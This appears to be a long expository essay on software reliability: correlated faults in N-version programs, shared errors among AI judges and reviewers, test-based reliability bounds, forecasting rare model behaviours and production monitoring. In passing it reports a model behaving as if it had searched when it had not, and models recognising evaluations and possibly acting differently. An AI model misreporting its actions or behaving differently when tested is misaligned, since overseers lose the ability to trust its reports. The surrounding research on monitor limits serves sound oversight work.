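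Similar mistakes did not always cause failures on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. Yet some faults in unrelated parts of different programs made those programs fail on the same inputs. Counting similar faults is therefore a poor way to judge whether versions, or checks, will fail together.

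Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may remove most of the mistakes that only one programmer would make and leave the ones that many people make. If so, the faults that have survived several checks are the most likely to survive another.

### The criticisms and the reply

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and some of his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had used a casual process and that 200 tests were too few. They also cited a different result from their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six programs were written under stricter rules and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

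In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said the 200 tests were required for entry, after the students had done their own testing. They also said the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the six programs, not coincident failures, and had not tested independence. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

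The reply is convincing on the narrow point about independence, especially since a NASA-led group reached the same conclusion with 20 programs developed by a method similar to the critics' own. Some doubts about the experiment's relevance remain, because the programmers were students and each program was at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs.

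They also did not claim that using several versions was useless. The average failure rate in their experiment fell more than fifteenfold, from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly 0.0000015. That difference matters a great deal for an aircraft, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need.

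### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Commissioning 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI agents can now write them cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models, which used five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

Of those programs, 27 (more than half) made no mistakes on a million inputs, but the others tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently (*z* = 29.2). Using different programming languages often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

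The most common mistake was calculating the wrong circle. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The same misunderstanding appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, so using a different language did not prevent it.

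Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed on any of the million inputs, so choosing one of those would have worked better than the average group of three, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

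A larger experiment used many problems instead of one. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers measured what fraction of the possible benefit voting delivered:

*effectiveness = gain from voting ÷ gain that independent failures would have given*

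An effectiveness of 1 means the programs failed as if they were independent, and 0 means voting gained nothing. Groups of five programs that included different models scored 0.44, while groups from a single model scored 0.24. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed how often programs failed together. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones, even though programmers most need a second check at boundaries like the shop's $50 order.

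Some of the 12 models were small or old, including Claude 3 Haiku. The independence calculation treats all the tests of one kind for a problem as equally difficult, so part of the measured correlation comes from some tests being harder than others. For a team that relies on voting, it makes no difference whether programs fail together because they share a mistake or because the test is hard.

### AI models that check other models

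When one AI model reviews another's code, the review helps only if the reviewer notices the writer's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

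After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that models from the same developer agreed on more of their mistakes, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Goel and colleagues (2025) that reached the same conclusion with a different measure. That measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to every option, rather than just the option they choose.

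When two models are stronger, the second is less likely to disagree with the first one's mistakes. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a pair of them does not necessarily let more faults through. Some of the agreement may also come from the test questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

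Agreement on wrong answers also distorts the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. That model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

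A checker with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing a model called Jev with three ordinary language models that reason before they answer. Jev reads a piece of work and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. All four models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria.

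The researchers compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that independent errors would give a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct verdict. The effect was similar but smaller for a second model of Jev's type, made by Perplexity, with 86.5% repeated against 47.9% expected.

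In this study an error is a disagreement with human raters, and the raters often disagreed among themselves. They were split on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several raters. The models may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew. Some of the "errors" are therefore arguable. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch looked at all of Jev's errors, not only the most confident ones, the language models repeated them more often than expected on all seven sets of graded texts, by about 9 to 34 percentage points.

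The overlap limited what a second judge could add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the first judge, Jev, decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. The system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when it used the cheaper language models, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. It often cut the cost by more than half.

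### Accuracy and correlation

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two ways in which a pair of checkers can let the same mistake through. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept as true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then

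*false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Littlewood and Miller's formula, with the covariance written as a correlation, gives the share of false claims that two models will both accept. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of false claims will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Reducing each model's error rate to 7% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.8%.

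Those correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' study of 15 models with openly available weights. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models came from different companies.

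The larger gain that Nogueira and colleagues found from combining different models is consistent with this, because they compared different models with repeated attempts by the same model. Gorbett and colleagues always paired two different models and tested whether choosing them from different families also helped. Using a second model seems to help more than repeating the first, but choosing one from another family adds little. Sion and April's experiment on AI-written tests fits this pattern, since a verifier from another company did no better than the original builder.

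Larger panels have the same limitation. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI judges supplied about as much independent information as two would.

Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors, even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, this test can't distinguish them from two models that are both right. In a code review, a team could ask whether a customer should pay for delivery on a $50 order, and then whether delivery should be free. Two reviewers working from the same mistaken rule would answer both questions consistently but incorrectly.

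### Whether people miss the same faults as automated checks

A human reviewer can be much less accurate than an automated check and still be worth keeping. The check described earlier, which misses 10% of easy faults and 90% of hard ones, leaves 18% of all faults undetected. Adding a second check of exactly the same kind would cut that to 9%. Adding a reviewer who missed half of all faults would have the same effect, provided the reviewer was as likely to find a hard fault as an easy one. A reviewer who missed 45% of easy faults and 95% of hard ones would also miss half overall, but 12.6% of faults would escape both the check and the reviewer.

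The evidence about which reviewer is more realistic is indirect. Basili and Selby's code readers and testers were good at finding different kinds of fault, which suggests that reading and testing also miss different kinds. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters on every set of texts with graded scales. The models may have shared a mistake that the humans avoided, or the raters may have been following rules nobody had given the models.

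Ron and colleagues note that in the 1986 experiment, as in their own, most of the coincident failures came from a few kinds of fault, particularly in geometric calculations. People and AI models working from the same specification therefore had trouble with similar parts of it, which is a reason to expect their failures to overlap. The two experiments used different sets of inputs, so they don't show how often a person's program and an AI model's program would fail together.

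Automated tests also inherit the mistakes of the people who write them. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people designing tests will probably make the same mistakes that many programmers make.

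### Adding a different kind of check

Littlewood and colleagues had data that allowed a direct comparison between repeating a check and adding a different one. In a laboratory experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs, 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by functional testing. There were two programs with eight planted faults each, all taken from real mistakes at signalling contractors. For every fault, the researchers recorded the share of readers and the share of testers who missed it, then calculated how many faults different combinations would leave:

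| Checks applied | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One person reads, one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A reader paired with a tester missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers, even though readers found more faults than testers on average. In the second program, the mixed pair also missed fewer faults than it would have if the two people's misses had been independent. One fault in that program was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

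This is good evidence that reading and testing complement each other, but it comes from 16 faults and student volunteers. People carried out both methods, so it isn't direct evidence about replacing one of them with software. The researchers moved the work to a laboratory partly because the contractors' reading and testing were not independent. The same could easily happen in a software company, for example if a reviewer reads less carefully after seeing that all the tests passed.

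Mathematically, if running check A twice would leave as many faults as running check B twice, then running each once will leave no more than that, and usually fewer. Littlewood and colleagues extend this result to several methods under similar conditions and conclude that a team should spread its effort across them as evenly as possible. For example, a team with five checks to run and three equally useful methods does better to use two methods twice and the other once than to use one method three times.

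A different check can be so weak that repeating a strong one works better. In the earlier example, following the original check with one that missed 60% of both easy and hard faults would leave 10.8% of faults undetected, compared with 9% from repeating the original. Replacing human review with a second AI reviewer could therefore be reasonable if the human reviewers miss most faults, but it would be a mistake if they were finding the faults that both AI reviewers miss.

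To find out whether its checks miss the same faults, a team could follow the railway researchers and plant known faults in its own code, run every check on all of them, and record which checks missed which faults. In the second railway program, readers missed 44% of the faults and testers missed 49%, but those overall rates don't show how well the two methods worked together.

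## How much reliability a run of passed tests can show

A team can plant faults in its own code to learn what its checks miss. More often, it runs its tests, sees no failures and has to decide how much that proves. Passing every test can't show that a program has no faults, but under strict conditions it puts an upper limit on how often the program will fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in real use, and a team tests it on *n* inputs picked at random from that use. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a clean run, set that probability to 5%:

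*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a program passes *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 passes, the bound is 1%. If the true probability were higher than that, fewer than 5% of 300-test runs would have no failures. The chance that the program is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 ÷ *n*. If one of the *n* tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

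To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses, a team therefore needs about 30,000 passes. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure. A computer could run the shop's delivery function that many times in moments. Testing is harder in aviation, where regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. The same rule then requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

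The aviation requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a system failing once in a billion hours would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft may carry many such systems.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very high reliability

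Repairing each fault that testing exposes and projecting the improvement forward, in the hope of saving time, brings diminishing returns, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can give confidence in the repair only through another long run without failures.

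Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through such a projection. Removing faults from one experimental program had cut its probability of failing on an input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend to a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Meeting that requirement would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

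Running several versions and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to show that the versions rarely fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. A team that took that result as proof that the versions fail independently could calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

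They allow an exception for slow systems, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. For a system that only just meets their requirement, with each test lasting a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before one failure is more than a million years if the system handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years if it handles one a day. A flight-control system can't be slowed down to take advantage of this.

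Since 1993, faster computers have made huge simulated test runs possible. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are right. Three billion random orders would all pass if the shop checked them against the mistaken rule "over $50". Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

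A 1993 paper suggests designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of that failure rate.

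### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate seems before testing, and then updates it with the results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the probability that a program will run for another *t* hours without failing, after *t₀* hours without failure, is

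*((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ*

where *a* and *b* describe the prior. Somebody who claims to know nothing can use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After 1,000 clean hours, that person should expect an even chance of another 1,000. Somebody who starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000,000 already believes that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. A thousand clean hours raises that figure to 1,001,000, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before testing began.

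A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody had a view beforehand of its chance of success, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

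The number of passed tests needed to support a reliability claim may also depend heavily on parts of the prior that nobody can justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show this by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 tests without a failure support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then kept only two facts from the prior, the chance that the failure probability is below one in a million and the chance that it is below one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior consistent with both, the same claim needed 46,861 tests.

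A more promising approach starts with the probability that the program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. Suppose the evidence justifies a 90% chance of perfection but gives no information about the failure rate if the program does have faults. After 30,000 clean tests, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives at least a 97% chance of another 30,000 uses without failure, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. For any number of future uses, the chance is at least 90%.

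This argument can cover periods too long to test, but someone has to justify the 90%. A single failure also undermines it by proving that the program was not perfect. With no other evidence about the program's reliability, the worst-case chance of future success then falls to zero.

Developers can also build evidence in stages, as Bishop and colleagues have proposed for self-driving vehicles. A small deployment limits the early risk, and each safe period helps to justify the next expansion (comparing a canary group with the old version needs its own sample-size calculation). Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this proposal in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* and warn that the records have to be detailed enough. If a vehicle's log counts its hazard alarm's errors without separating missed hazards from false alarms, even an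 assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### Tests have to match real use

The rule of three applies only if the tests follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If 2% of the shop's orders come from non-members who spend exactly $50, a random sample of 150 real orders has a 95% chance of including at least one such order. The programmer's tests with baskets of $30 and $80 don't support any bound on the failure rate, however many times they pass. Tests that an engineer aims at boundary values are better at finding faults, but they don't provide a bound either, because nobody knows what share of real orders they represent.

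The tests must also be independent. Running one basket 1,000 times is closer to one test than to 1,000, and the links between tests are often less obvious than in this example. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even very slight correlations can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak, more passes can reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor should have. This can happen because a long run of passes may mean that the tests resemble one another rather than that failures are rare.

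A bound can also expire when customers change their behaviour. If only one order in 10,000 triggers the shop's fault, a team that tests 3,000 random orders has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If the shop then sells $50 gift vouchers and one order in ten triggers it, the failure rate has risen a thousandfold without any change to the code. More generally, if a share *d* of future use is of a kind that the tests never included, and the rest is unchanged, the upper bound becomes

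*(1 − d) × 3 ÷ n + d*

If a system passes 30,000 tests but 1% of its actual use is of a new kind that the tests didn't cover, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%. More tests of the old kind would barely lower that bound.

Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that past and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating records don't contain that combination, because maintenance is not normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will stop doing its job, however good its record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

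### Estimating what testing has not reached

Testers can learn something about the behaviour they haven't seen from how often they have seen the rest. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *n* random inputs have produced *f₁* kinds of behaviour exactly once each, then

*chance that the next input produces something new ≈ f₁ ÷ n*

This is because exactly *f₁* of the *n* inputs showed a behaviour that none of the others showed. The next input should differ from the earlier ones roughly as often as each of those differs from the rest, so its chance of showing a new behaviour is about *f₁*/*n*.

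Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. Suppose the tool has tried 10,000 inputs, and 20 of the paths the program took came up only once. The next input then has about a 0.2% chance of taking a new path, or about one new path every 500 inputs. If 200 paths had come up only once, the tool would still be finding a new path about every 50 inputs, and stopping would be premature.

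If no input has failed so far, the rule of three already limits the failure rate to 0.03%, which is tighter than 0.2%. But the rule of three needs an oracle to recognise failures, whereas the Good–Turing estimate only needs a way to tell one behaviour from another. The estimate can therefore show that much of a program remains unexplored even when nobody can tell whether the outputs are right, though it can't show whether the unexplored part contains faults. It also assumes that inputs are always generated in the same way, which is doubtful for a fuzzer that changes its inputs in response to what it finds.

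### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a safe answer in testing doesn't rule out a dangerous one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring the probability that a query produces the unwanted output, even if that output never appears. When the unwanted output is a specific text, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word.

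The riskiest queries matter most. As the number of queries grows, so does the highest probability among them, and the researchers found that this growth often follows a pattern. If the highest probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies *k* by about the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the output |
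|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

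OpenAI has since tried to forecast misbehaviour from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked.

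For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

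Sample size still limits what replaying conversations can find. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. This threshold is higher than the one in 233,000 given by the rule of three because they assumed that auditors might need ten examples to notice a pattern, and allowed for up to ten new patterns. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

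Other researchers are trying to estimate the probability of rarer events with the same amount of computing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift computing towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the unwanted output, and report more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model to predict the results of a great many attempts from a few, for example when an attacker keeps retrying. These estimates also need checking, because *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that an existing method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

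### What human reading offers instead

Human reading, which has no such sample-size formula, can find faults that random testing would almost never trigger. A reviewer who sees "more than 50" in the delivery function can recognise the mistake whether $50 orders arrive every hour or once a century.

A reviewer's approval doesn't bound the failure rate the way a run of passed tests can. Suppose 20% of changes contain a fault, and reviewers catch half of the faulty changes and approve everything else. About 11% of approved changes are then faulty (0.10 ÷ 0.90). Calculating that figure requires knowing how often programmers make mistakes and how often reviewers notice them, and it doesn't measure how often, if ever, the remaining faults will cause failures.

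## What monitoring catches after release, and what it misses

Users soon give a released program more inputs than any team could test, including combinations nobody thought of. Monitoring can therefore catch faults nobody predicted, but only if some measurement changes when the program goes wrong. Until that change is clear enough to act on, the fault keeps harming users.

### Canary releases

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary release as a controlled experiment. The release system randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one, and each version sends events to a central log. The system blocks the new version if bad events, such as errors, rise significantly or good ones, such as completed sign-ins, fall.

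How long this takes depends mostly on the size of the difference. Suppose the share of bad results rises from *p₁* to *p₂*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

requests. If a new version raises the share of failed requests from 1% to 20%, about 40 requests in each group are enough, and a busy site receives those in seconds.

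Suppose a fault in an AI service affects 0.8% of requests, and the rate of bad answers among those rises from 5% to 55%. The overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points (0.008 × 50), from 5% to 5.4%. Detecting that rise takes about 48,000 requests in each group. Somebody also has to grade them all, because the server returns bad answers as quickly as good ones. A team that graded 2,000 answers a day from each group would need 24 days, and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the fault.

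If the grader misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly marks down 5% of good ones, the measured difference shrinks to 0.3 points and the number of requests needed in each group rises to about 141,000. Comparing only the affected requests with normal ones would take fewer than 20 of each, but the team would already have to suspect what the affected requests had in common.

Engineers want to stop a harmful release early, so they check the results repeatedly. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall chance from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests keep the overall chance at the chosen level by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Netflix uses them to stop bad canary releases automatically, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). Its tests compare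 whole distributions as well as averages, so they can detect a version that slows only the slowest requests.

A canary release also relies on the software that divides up the users. Microsoft normally sends a change to a test group with no customer data, then to its own staff and finally to customers, in five stages over several days. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes the company's explanation of an outage in which a fault in the release system sent a change to all five stages at once.

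### Threshold alerts

Once a release is complete, a monitor has no control group for comparison, so it relies on a fixed limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor at Microsoft. It calculates the share of one service's calls to other services that failed over the past 60 minutes, and opens a high-severity incident if that share exceeds 4%. It also attaches a list of the errors it counted. In the paper's example, the engineers learned the cause from a message in that list about expired security keys.

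Averaging over an hour delays the alarm. If 1% of calls normally fail and traffic is steady, a jump to 20% pushes the hourly average past the 4% limit after about nine and a half minutes. A jump to 5% takes 45 minutes, and a jump to 3.9% never sets off the alarm. A lower limit or a shorter period would detect failures sooner but produce more false alarms. There is no settled method for choosing the limit and period. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) reports that developers create monitors by trial and error and from knowledge shared within their teams.

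The shop could set an alert for any $50 order that includes a delivery charge, but someone who thought of that would probably have written a test for it before release.

### Automatic rollback

An automatic rollback starts with an alarm. The system looks up which change came shortly before it, stops the release, returns users to the previous version and checks whether the measurement goes back to normal. If it doesn't, the system alerts a person. Rollback therefore works only if the alarm can be traced to a particular change and the old version can handle data written by the new one. When the old version is still running beside the new one, switching back can take seconds, so most of the delay comes from detection.

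Chen and colleagues examined severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services and found that engineers resolved 15.2% by rolling back code or configuration and only 7.6% by repairing code. A rollback is quicker because engineers don't have to understand the fault first.

Some systems can restore themselves. On September 30, 2026, some of the gateways that connect customers' networks to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could not fetch their routing settings and lost their connections. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the gateways kept trying to fetch them for about 30 minutes, then loaded the last settings known to work and reconnected. A shorter wait would have ended the failure sooner, but the gateways could then have loaded out-of-date settings after every brief interruption. Automated monitoring detected the lost connections at 20:43 UTC, but engineers did not pause further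 gateway updates until 21:45.

### AI classifiers and the base-rate problem

An AI classifier can look for faults that don't change error counts. Given a user's request and the reply, it scores how likely the reply is to have a particular defect, such as dangerous instructions or a false claim. If the score passes a cutoff, the system blocks the reply, saves it for a person to review or adds it to a count. The classifier needs access to the text and a clear definition of a bad reply. It can act before the user sees any of the reply, so it is potentially the fastest of these monitors.

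However, most of its alarms may be wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of faulty replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones, and that one reply in 10,000 is faulty. Out of a million replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty replies | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 sound replies | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Checking them all at one minute each would take a person about 168 hours. That is far less work than reading a million replies, but someone who has just dismissed 99 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

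The problem arises because the fault is rare. If one reply in 100 were faulty, about half of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A team could also pass flagged replies to a second classifier with the same error rates. If the two made mistakes independently, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. However, Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges often repeat one another's mistakes.

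A classifier that is unreliable on single replies can still reveal a change in the fault rate across many. If a new version raised the share of faulty replies from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the share flagged would rise from 1.0% to 1.9%. A canary comparison could detect that rise with about 2,600 replies in each group, without anyone checking which flagged replies were faulty.

Classifiers can also fail. Chen and colleagues attributed 3.8% of severe incidents to content filters that let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests and replies.

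### Who notices cloud incidents

Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services:

| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
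| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to resolve (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people who noticed incidents included engineers as well as customers, so these figures do not show how often a customer noticed first. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed, so monitors missed at least as much as the table shows.

Part of the gap comes from how new the AI services were. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many used monitors adapted from other kinds of service. The kind of failure also contributed. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the model returned a poor or inappropriate result without an error, or a content filter malfunctioned, and users often had to report these incidents themselves. Monitors have probably improved since early 2024, but they still need some way to judge the content of an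 answer.

The false-alarm rates are much lower than the 99% in the classifier example. Microsoft's monitors mostly measured service-wide figures such as failure rates, and problems in those figures are far more common than a fault that affects one reply in 10,000. Monitors sent 90.7% of the AI incidents they detected to the right team at the first attempt, and engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had reported them.

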